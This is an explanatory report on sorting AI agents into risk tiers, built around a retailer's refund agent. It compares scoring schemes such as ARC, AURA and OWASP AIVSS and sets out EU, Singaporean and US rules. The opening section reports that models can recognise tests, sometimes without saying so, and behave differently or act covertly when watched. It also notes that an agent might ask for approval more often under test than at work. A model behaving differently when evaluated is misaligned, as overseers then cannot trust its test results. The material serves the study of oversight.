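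Models vary widely in how often they mention tests in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. But in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of cases in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates, but warns that models may be aware of a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this warning, as it found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined.

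The evidence is mixed on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments in which researchers altered how aware a model seemed to be. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. The effect probably depends on the model and the task, so a company can't correct its test scores by a standard amount.

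*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour fits what people intend, because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

The retailer can make its tests harder for the agent to spot. A customer called "Test User" with order number 12345 is an obvious clue, so the retailer should use past claims with realistic names and amounts, and block each payment at the last step. It should also have clerks check a random sample of live refunds. If the agent makes mistakes on 1% of test claims and 4% of live ones, the retailer should plan for 4%, whatever caused the difference.

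### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. They propose that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent operates with a given model, set of tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

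The process would go like this:

1. The developer gives the issuer a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is a documented argument that the agent stays at or below a particular level.
2. The issuer runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the case, the issuer grants the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a changed agent or a better case.
4. If the agent's tools, model or environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate. Minor changes could get a quicker review.

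Other developers and agents could read the certificate. A supplier, for instance, might want to know whether the refund agent in deployment (c) checks with a person before agreeing to terms. Certificates could also guide further testing. Feng and colleagues suggest looking more closely at long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, and at how L2 and L3 agents decide when to ask for feedback.

To choose a level, the developer could run their assisted evaluation, which adds help round by round to find the least an agent needs. The helper can be a person or another AI system. With 200 refund claims and a threshold of 95%, the results might be:

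| Round | User's involvement | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (L5) | 80% | Fail |
| 2 | Approves or rejects actions (L4) | 90% | Fail |
| 3 | Also gives advice and preferences (L3) | 96% | Pass |

The agent gets L3 after 600 attempts. An agent that needed L1 would take five rounds, or 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this burden and suggest starting at the level the tester expects. If the tester started at L3, this agent would pass, then fail at L4, so testing could stop after 400 attempts. The pass is uncertain, though, because with 192 successes in 200 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 98%.

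Knowing how much help an agent needs also doesn't show whether it will act with less involvement than its level requires, which the certificate is meant to rule out. An agent could need advice to reach 96% and still fail to ask for it when nobody offers. The issuer would have to test separately whether the agent stops and asks.

Another objection is that Feng and colleagues would issue the certificate to the developer, but the deployer decides much of how the agent runs. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues argue that a vendor's certificate can't establish how autonomous a deployment is. They would rate the deployment one level higher than its settings suggest if clerks approve every draft without reading it. The certificate could therefore become wrong without any change to the agent. Feng and colleagues do tie the certificate to an environment, which helps if the issuer tests the agent in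 the retailer's own workflow, but each customer would then need a separate certificate.

Certificates may also go out of date quickly. A provider that updates its model every few weeks would need frequent renewals, and a quick review might miss a change in when the agent asks for approval. As with other evaluations, an agent that recognises the test might ask for approval more often than it does at work.

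Even an accurate certificate covers only autonomy. An L4 agent that can pay £50 and one that can pay £100,000 could hold the same certificate, so a buyer would still need to test authority and task success.

Hsu and colleagues propose a record for each deployment instead, with three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the company compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, an independent assessor tests it there. Each part of the record has its own level, and the lowest becomes the overall level. If an assessor has tested the refund agent's permissions but the retailer has only documents showing that clerks review the agent's drafts, the whole record is at Level 1. To raise that part's level, an assessor needs the retailer's approval logs, which record how long clerks spend on each draft and how often they change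 or reject one.

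## Turning the classification into a risk tier

Tests can show the retailer how often its refund agent makes mistakes. To decide how closely to supervise the agent, the retailer also needs to assign each deployment a risk tier, such as low, medium or high. A profile alone doesn't determine the tier, because it describes the deployment but not how much harm to expect from it.

### From a profile to a risk

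Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The profile doesn't record the number of refunds, so two retailers running deployment (b) can have identical profiles but very different losses. If 1% of refunds are wrong and each wrong one costs £32, a retailer that pays 20 refunds a day loses about £6 a day, while one that pays 20,000 loses about £6,400.

Controls can change both parts of the risk. A clerk who stops 8 out of 10 wrong drafts makes a loss less likely, while a daily cap on refunds limits how large it can get. Risk managers call the risk before controls "inherent" and the risk that remains "residual".

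If the tier determines the controls, the retailer shouldn't count those controls when it sets the tier. Otherwise a deployment could qualify as low-risk because a clerk checks every refund, and then lose the clerk because low-risk deployments don't need one. The retailer can avoid this by treating the clerk's approval as a fixed part of deployment (a) and assessing the deployment as a new one if it removes the clerk.

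### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose the retailer scores two other agents from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on autonomy, authority, reversibility and data sensitivity. A payroll assistant answers questions from the personnel team and changes nothing, but it reads salary records, so it scores 1, 1, 1 and 3. A page editor updates product descriptions, with a manager able to step in, and scores 2 on all four.

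| Method | How it works here | Payroll assistant | Page editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | Add the scores and divide by four | 1.5 | 2 |
| Weighted score | The same, but data sensitivity counts five times | 2.25 | 2 |
| Highest value | Take the worst score | 3 | 2 |
| Decision rules | Apply written conditions in order | Low | Medium |

In this example, an agent is high risk if regulated data can leave the company unchecked, medium risk if the agent can change anything customers see, and low risk otherwise.

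The page editor is riskier under the average and the decision rules, and the payroll assistant is riskier under the other two methods. Each method has a typical weakness:

- An average lets several good scores cancel a bad one.
- A weighted score can give more importance to the dimensions that matter most, but someone has to choose the weights, and the choice may settle the result.
- The highest value ignores everything except the worst score, so an agent with one 3 gets the same tier as an agent with ten.
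- Decision rules can take combinations into account, such as sensitive data together with a way out of the company. However, they can miss cases that nobody thought of when writing them.

### The objection to averaging

The scores 1, 2 and 3 are ordered categories. A 3 is worse than a 2, but nothing shows that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2. If the retailer had labelled the levels 1, 2 and 6, the order would be the same, but the payroll assistant's average would be 2.25, above the page editor's 2. An average that depends on arbitrary labels isn't a good basis for deciding which agent is riskier.

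Weighted scores have the same problem. Taking the highest value avoids it, as do decision rules, because both methods use only the order of the levels. But taking the highest value treats a 3 on one dimension as about as serious as a 3 on another, which is doubtful when one dimension is memory and the other is the power to make payments.

A company could justify an average by showing that agents with higher averages cause larger losses, but most companies haven't had enough incidents to show this.

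### Grids of likelihood and impact

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with a few categories on each axis and a rating in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It also finds that they can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

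A risk grid can give a smaller risk a higher rating. Suppose the retailer uses a two-by-two grid that divides likelihood at 50% a year and losses at £50,000. A risk is low if both values are below these thresholds, high if both are above them, and medium otherwise.

| What goes wrong | Chance in a year | Loss | Rating | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays some refunds twice after timeouts | 60% | £5,000 | Medium | £3,000 |
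| The agent applies last year's returns policy | 40% | £40,000 | Low | £16,000 |
| A fraudster redirects refunds | 5% | £60,000 | Medium | £3,000 |

The risk rated low has an average loss more than five times as large as either of the others. A manager who followed the grid would deal with the two smaller risks first. In this case the grid does worse than chance, because it ranks both smaller risks above the larger one, while a coin toss would get each comparison right half the time.

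Cox shows that this can happen when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more likely harms tend to be milder. Eight to Late (2009), a blog post about Cox's paper, notes that this pattern is quite common. Refund agents seem likely to fit it too, since small overpayments probably happen more often than large frauds.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends using fully quantitative methods instead. Defenders value the simplicity of the matrices. *The risk matrix approach*, which used a five-by-five grid in developing medical guidelines, notes faults such as poor resolution but still describes the grid as a concise way to weigh probability against impact.

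People can also disagree about what belongs in each cell. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (EFSA is the European Food Safety Authority) cites a 2013 study by Bull and Watt in which different people gave vastly different evaluations. It also warns that matrices become cumbersome with more than two inputs, and an agent's profile has many more than two.

For refunds, the retailer can replace the grid with error rates from its tests, volumes from its logs and maximum amounts from the payment system. It has much less data on harms such as a leak of customers' addresses. A grid may still help staff discuss those harms, provided that each category has a stated range and nobody multiplies the category numbers.

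### How TrustX ARC sets a tier

The TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC), which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, is meant for agents that organisations build themselves. It scores each agent on twelve dimensions:

| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
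| Decision scope | The task in hand | A function or domain | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read or advise | Create or change content | Full authority to execute transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole enterprise, or the public |
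| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Orchestrates fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines some data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences |
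| Data egress | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths |

The user also picks one of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels, L1 to L5. The printed rules then assign a tier:

- Low: every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Medium: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 also raise an agent to medium if it is borderline between low and medium.
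- High: any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is L5.

The average never changes the tier. For the average to reach 1.5, at least one score must be 2 or 3, and that score already makes the agent medium or high. Liu and colleagues write that averaging helps separate medium from low, but their examples don't depend on it. Their knowledge assistant averages only 1.17 and is still medium, because it scores 2 for both memory and data.

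Apart from the autonomy level, the risk tier therefore depends only on the highest score. Of the 531,441 possible profiles, only the one with twelve 1s is low risk. Another 4,095 are medium, and the remaining 527,345, or about 99%, are high.

Real agents aren't spread evenly over the possible profiles, so the share of high-risk agents in a company would be smaller. But it could still be large. If each dimension independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, the share with at least one 3 would be

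1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

So about 72% of agents would be high-risk, even though a 3 would be unusual on any one dimension. To keep the high-risk share down to 20%, only about 1.8% of agents could score 3 on each dimension. In practice, high scores probably occur together, since an agent that reaches outside systems often has several ways to send data out. The more they occur together, the lower the share would be, down to 10% if the same agents scored 3 on everything.

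The rule also magnifies scoring mistakes. If an assessor has an independent 2% chance of wrongly recording a 3 on each dimension, about 22% of agents that should have no 3s will get at least one and be placed in the high tier.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that ARC is too restrictive. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, because an average would hide the issues that matter most. For example, a decision support system that uses regulated medical or financial data averages 1.42, but ARC rates it high-risk because it scores 3 for data sensitivity. They also expect early warnings to encourage developers to build safeguards that help a product last.

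This argument works for a property that can cause serious harm on its own. Having no memory doesn't make an agent that can send out patients' records much safer. The argument works less well for properties that matter only in combination. An agent that remembers which font a manager likes would score 3 for persistence and land in the same tier as one that pays suppliers unsupervised. And if most of a company's agents are in the high tier, the tier no longer helps staff choose which to check first.

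None of the twelve dimensions measures how often the agent makes mistakes, so the tier mostly reflects how bad a failure could be.

Liu and colleagues do little to validate their scoring. They score one typical configuration for each of their seven types of agent and call the results illustrative. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that a score describes an agent only at one point in time, but they don't test whether assessors agree or whether high-tier agents cause more harm.

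One of their examples also seems inconsistent with the rubric. They say transaction agents make purchases and payments but give them 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Under the rubric, transaction agents should probably get 3, which would move them from medium to high risk.

### Three other scoring schemes

Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four scores:

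risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact

It too focuses on severity, since the assessor considers the worst outcome if the system failed or someone misused it. The assessor can lower the autonomy score for enforced guardrails such as approval steps and rollbacks.

Multiplying category numbers makes a stronger assumption than averaging them, because it treats a 3 as three times as risky as a 1. The document's text describes a five-point scale, but its table runs from 1 to 3. Its example multiplies scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3 and gives 48 instead of 54. It also doesn't define which totals count as low, medium or high, so a retailer that scored deployment (b) as 2 on everything would get 16 and have no way to turn that into a tier. The document does sensibly advise users to keep the four separate scores, because two systems with the same total can have very different risks.

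Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score single actions instead of whole deployments. Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 1 and a weight. If an action has only one context, such as an untrusted website, the result is

γ = 100 × (sum of weight × score) / (sum of weights)

Under the sample thresholds, the system automatically approves an action that scores below 30, applies safeguards if it scores between 30 and 60, and refers it to a person if it scores above 60. In the one worked case, a web agent tries to submit a sign-up form with someone's personal data. The action scores 58, so the agent must first confirm which email address to use and verify the user.

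AURA also calculates the variance of the scores to find risks that an average would hide. Suppose five dimensions have equal weight, and a refund scores 0.9 on reversibility and 0.1 on the other four. The total is 26, which is low enough for automatic approval, but the variance is high. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outlying scores in such cases. A company would need to let the variance check override automatic approval, or the refund could be paid before anyone reviews it.

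A language model can do the scoring in AURA, but the paper acknowledges that language models alone can't assess risk reliably in most contexts, so the system asks a person when a score is uncertain. The paper doesn't test whether the scores predict harm.

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has a system called AIVSS that scores a security flaw in an agent. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to March 2026. It starts from the flaw's score on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

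AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M

Here B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw and is 0.97 by default. M is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

Suppose customers can slip instructions to the refund agent in their messages, and this flaw has a CVSS score of 5. If the ten factors add up to 3 in deployment (a), the result is 6.5, which is medium. If they add up to 5 in deployment (b), the result is 7.4, which is high. Strong safeguards multiply the result by 0.67, which would reduce the second score to 5.0. They would also reduce the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong safeguards can rate higher than medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and chosen by consensus.

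OWASP warns against averaging its final scores across flaws because the scores are ordered categories. The same objection applies to its formula, which adds ten factors as if half a point meant the same for memory as for autonomy.

### The refund agent's three deployments

Here is a full set of ARC scores for the refund agent, assuming that staff can pause it at any time in (b) and (c), that it deletes its notes when a case closes, and that a buyer approves supplier terms in (c).

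| Dimension | (a) | (b) | (c) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 2 | A clerk sends every refund in (a) but not in (b) or (c) |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | 2 | Supplier terms affect the whole returns department |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 2 | 2 | In (b) and (c), an early mistake can lead straight to a payment |
| Action authority | 1 | 3 | 3 | (a) only proposes refunds |
| System reach | 2 | 2 | 3 | (c) reaches suppliers' systems |
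| Blast radius | 1 | 3 | 3 | (b) and (c) deal directly with the public |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | 2 | The agent keeps notes until the case closes |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 2 | A clerk can delete a draft, but money is harder to recover |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 | 2 | (c) can call the stock agent |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 2 | Orders and addresses are confidential |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 1 | 2 | (c) combines customers' complaints with suppliers' terms |
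| Data egress | 1 | 2 | 3 | (a) writes to a clerk, (b) to the customer, and (c) also to outside agents |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 28 | |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.92 | 2.33 | |
| Tier under ARC | Medium | High | High | |
| Tier under the average | Low | Medium | Medium | |

An average below 1.5 is low, one from 1.5 up to 2.5 is medium, and one of 2.5 or above is high. The autonomy levels don't change the ARC tiers, because no deployment is at L5 and all are already at least medium.

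Averaging the scores puts every deployment one tier lower than ARC does. Deployment (a) is medium under ARC because it reads several systems, keeps notes and handles confidential data, but its nine 1s bring the average down. Deployment (b) is high under ARC because it makes payments and deals with the public. Both of those score 3, but its ten other scores are lower and reduce the average.

Neither result is quite right for the retailer. ARC doesn't distinguish (b) from (c), although a bad supplier deal could cost far more than a £50 refund. The average ranks (c) above (b), but both still come out as medium. An agent would need six 3s, and 2s on everything else, to average 2.5. If the retailer divided the range from 1 to 3 into equal thirds, (c) would fall exactly on the boundary between medium and high.

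Assessors could disagree about the scores. Customers' names and addresses are personal data, which the law regulates, so a strict assessor could give all three deployments 3 for data sensitivity. Deployment (a) would then move to the high tier, although its average would rise only from 1.25 to 1.33. An assessor could also argue that authority limited to £50 isn't "full" authority to execute transactions. Lowering that score wouldn't move (b) out of the high tier, because (b) would still deal with the public.

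The profile shows how much each tier depends on any single score. One changed score would move (a) up to high, but two scores would have to fall to bring (b) down to medium, and four to lower the tier of (c). The retailer should therefore have a second assessor check the data sensitivity score for (a).

ARC also doesn't record the size of the payments. An agent that can pay £50 and one that can pay £50,000 both score 3, and adding a daily cap wouldn't change the tier. The Cloud Security Alliance's document, by contrast, rates a chatbot that issues refunds as medium because the company can correct its mistakes. The document gives the same rating to an inventory agent that negotiates prices with suppliers.

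The retailer could take account of amounts and controls by writing its own decision rules:

1. High: before anyone would notice and stop it, the deployment could lose more than £10,000 or do serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. Medium: rule 1 doesn't apply, but the agent can pay, promise or send something outside the company without a person's approval.
3. Low: everything else.

Deployment (a) is low risk, as long as the clerks really read the drafts. Deployment (b) is medium risk if the payment system caps refunds at £2,000 a day and someone reviews them daily. Without the cap, it could lose more than £10,000 in a day and would be high risk.

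Deployment (c) is high risk if a message from the agent could commit the retailer to a deal. In the earlier example, a misunderstanding led a supplier to collect 400 kettles instead of 40. At £32 each, the delivery would sell for £12,800. The deployment drops to medium risk if both companies agree in advance that no deal is final until a buyer confirms it.

These tiers depend on the £10,000 threshold, so a retailer that chose £15,000 would rate the kettle mistake as medium. But managers can discuss whether losing £10,000 in a day would be serious much more easily than they can say whether 2.5 is the right average. The rules also show which control would change the tier.

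### The risk that many agents share

All these schemes mainly rate one agent, action or flaw at a time, so they can miss a weakness that affects many agents at once. Suppose the retailer runs 40 deployments on the same model. Each has a daily cap of £2,000 and a 1% chance on any given day of failing badly and losing that full amount. Every deployment is medium under the retailer's rules.

| | Failures are independent | One flaw in the model affects all 40 |
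|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | £800 | £800 |
| Bad days | Losses exceed £6,000 on fewer than 1 day in 1,000 | Losses reach £80,000 on 1 day in 100 |

The average is the same in both columns but the worst days are very different, as in the comparison between 20 clerks and 20 copies of an agent. A faulty model update could cause the second pattern. The actual risk probably lies between the two columns, since agents with different tools and instructions won't all fail in the same way.

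ARC gives a multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it. This rule covers agents that work together, but the retailer's refund and stock-ordering agents may share a model without ever exchanging a message. Even if the rule applied to them, a system of 40 medium-tier agents would still be rated medium.

The Cloud Security Alliance comes closer. It raises a system's criticality score when a company depends heavily on one vendor and has no realistic substitute, and it asks whether a compromise could spread through model supply chains. However, the assessor answers these questions for one system at a time, so nobody adds up the losses across systems.

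The retailer can do that itself if its register shows which model each deployment uses. The worst daily losses of the 40 deployments add up to £80,000, well above the £10,000 threshold, so the model belongs in the high tier even though every deployment on it is medium. The retailer could then try each model update on a few deployments before the rest, and set a combined daily cap for all 40. Moving half of the deployments to another provider's model would also help, although different models often make the same mistakes.

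## How laws and official guidance sort agents

Laws and official guidance can sort agents by intended use, such as hiring or lending, or by properties such as autonomy and authority. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use, while Singapore's guidance on agents uses both.

Paying refunds isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, so all three deployments of the refund agent fall outside the Act's high-risk class. Sorting them by their properties would separate them, because (b) can pay out money by itself and (c) also deals with suppliers' agents.

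### How the EU AI Act assigns high-risk status

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system but aren't necessarily high-risk. The definition mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but more autonomy doesn't move a system into a higher risk class.

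Article 6 gives two routes to high-risk status:

- Regulated products. The system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product. The product must also need a safety assessment by an outside body.
- Listed uses. The provider intends the system for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

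*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an agent's status depends on its application domain, not its architecture. Lawmakers judged the risk of each domain in advance, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls an abstract risk assessment. Providers and deployers still have to assess some of the concrete risk.

A provider can claim an exception for a system in a listed area if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. Adding human approval is not enough to qualify, according to draft European Commission guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. On the autonomy scales described earlier, by contrast, adding an approval step would lower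 the agent's level.

One duty under the Act still applies to the refund agent if the retailer sells to EU customers. Since August 2026, people have had a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Customers who write to deployment (b) therefore have a right to know that an agent is answering.

### Agents with open-ended uses

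Sorting by use is harder when an agent can do almost any office job. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) base the classification on how the provider describes the agent. If the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising present the agent as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, it counts as high-risk.

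Suppose a provider sells an office assistant that "handles any task your team gives it". The assistant would probably be high-risk because it could rank job applicants, even if no customer used it that way. Terms of service that forbid using it for hiring wouldn't change that if the provider's advertising showed it sorting CVs.

A deployer can also make an agent high-risk. If the provider has excluded hiring but the retailer's personnel team sets the assistant up to rank applicants, the retailer has changed the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. It may struggle to meet them because it didn't build the agent and may not know how the provider tested it.

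Splitting the work between agents doesn't avoid the rules either. One agent might extract applicants' work histories, a second score them and a third produce the shortlist. According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They are also hard to apply to agents that choose their own steps. If a manager tells the office assistant to deal with her inbox, and the inbox contains job applications, the assistant might start ranking the candidates, although neither the provider nor the manager intended it to be used for hiring.

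The Commission could reply that this use was reasonably foreseeable, so the provider should have blocked it or treated the assistant as high-risk from the start. That would protect the applicants. But if the same reasoning applied to every general office agent, the high-risk class could become too large to help regulators choose which systems to check first.

Gardhouse and colleagues trace such problems to three assumptions in the Act: that a system has clear limits when someone deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a clearly defined role. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Running a vending machine isn't a listed use, so the Act wouldn't treat an agent like this as high-risk, however much money it could spend.

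### Duties of providers and deployers

Once a system is high-risk, the Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. The main duties are:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test accuracy and security, write documentation and instructions, and complete a conformity assessment | Choose competent people to oversee the system, and tell workers about it if it will affect them |
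| During use | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, watch for problems and keep the logs |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Give the overseers the training and authority they need |

A company that builds an agent for its own use has both sets of duties.

Autonomy matters at this stage because Article 14 requires oversight commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. If one hiring agent gives a recruiter a shortlist and another also emails rejections by itself, both are high-risk, but the second needs stronger oversight, such as a delay that lets a recruiter stop an email before it goes out. Context could matter too, since a recruiter with 20 applications can check far more of the agent's work than one with 2,000.

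Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these provisions suit agents designed to work largely without people. A provider can add a stop button, but the recruiter still has to notice the problem in time to press it.

### When the high-risk duties start

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
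|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out. Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another postponement, because the new dates don't depend on when the remaining standards appear.

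Systems already in use before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This rule could be hard to apply to an agent whose provider updates its model every few weeks. An update might leave the screens and instructions unchanged but alter which applicants the agent recommends.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary good-practice guidance written specifically for agents. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as the first of its kind in the world. IMDA released version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

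IMDA lists factors that affect the severity of a failure (impact) or its probability (likelihood). The refund agent's three deployments differ on most of them:

| Factor | Affects | Comparison of the refund deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Supplier deals in (c) involve larger sums |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | All three read customers' orders and addresses |
| Scope of actions | Impact | (a) only drafts, while (b) and (c) can pay |
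| Reversibility | Impact | A clerk can delete a draft, but money is harder to recover |
| Access to external systems | Both | (c) also exchanges messages with suppliers' agents |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | A clerk approves every refund only in (a) |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Negotiating is harder than checking a claim |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | The retailer bought the agent in all three cases |
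| System complexity | Likelihood | The agents in (c) respond to one another |

IMDA added the last two factors in version 1.5. Access to external systems affects both impact and likelihood, because an agent can leak data to outsiders and outsiders can send it malicious instructions.

The list has no weights or cut-offs, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent. The list is more useful for choosing controls. For an agent that handles a predictable process, IMDA suggests a written procedure that limits its choices. A fixed workflow may sometimes be better than an agent.

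IMDA also recommends controls already covered, such as software-enforced limits, a separate identity for each agent, and human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

IMDA suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour too, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This could catch a problem that a fixed payment limit would miss, like a £40 refund that is within the agent's limit but goes to a customer who paid only £12.

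The company then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. IMDA includes the example of Dayos, a business software company that uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It ended up with three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
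|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, subject to audits every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

The first tier seems too generous. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but only the password change itself can be undone. An impostor who gets a new password from the agent could copy confidential files long before the next audit.

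The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a lighter approval process. By default, MSD also restricts agents that come with third-party software to that software.

### United States banking guidance and other official schemes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to Liu and colleagues, its four functions are map, measure, manage and govern. The framework can help a company organise its work, but it covers AI in general and doesn't assign agents to risk tiers.

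Banking regulators have more specific guidance, but it doesn't cover agents. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced their 2011 guidance on the models banks use for tasks such as estimating losses. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. At a bank, it would cover a conventional statistical model that predicts which loans will default, but not a script like the retailer's overnight refund program, which is too simple, or an agent, which is too new.

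Despite the exclusion, the agencies expect banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for agents, as the same footnote states. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG (2026), and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned in July.

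A bank could reasonably borrow the guidance's method for its agents. Under this method, a bank first assesses a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. The bank then assesses the model's purpose and exposure, meaning how much its output affects the business. Like Singapore's factors, the method covers both a model's properties and its use. The guidance also recommends assessing risk across models that share data or assumptions, which would help a bank notice a flaw common to many of its agents.

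Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. British data protection law has a similar test, based on whether a person was meaningfully involved. Human involvement can therefore take a decision outside these rules, but it doesn't remove a system's high-risk status under the AI Act.

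### A hiring agent and a filing agent

Suppose the retailer has two more agents. The hiring agent reads job applications, scores them and gives a recruiter a ranked list. It can't contact applicants or change records. The filing agent runs every night without supervision. It renames documents on the company's shared drive, merges duplicates and deletes files it classifies as obsolete.

| | Hiring agent | Filing agent |
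|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Autonomy, authority and reversibility alone | Low risk | High risk |
| Singapore's factors | Serious effects on people and sensitive data, but few permitted actions | Less sensitive use, but the agent can delete files unsupervised |

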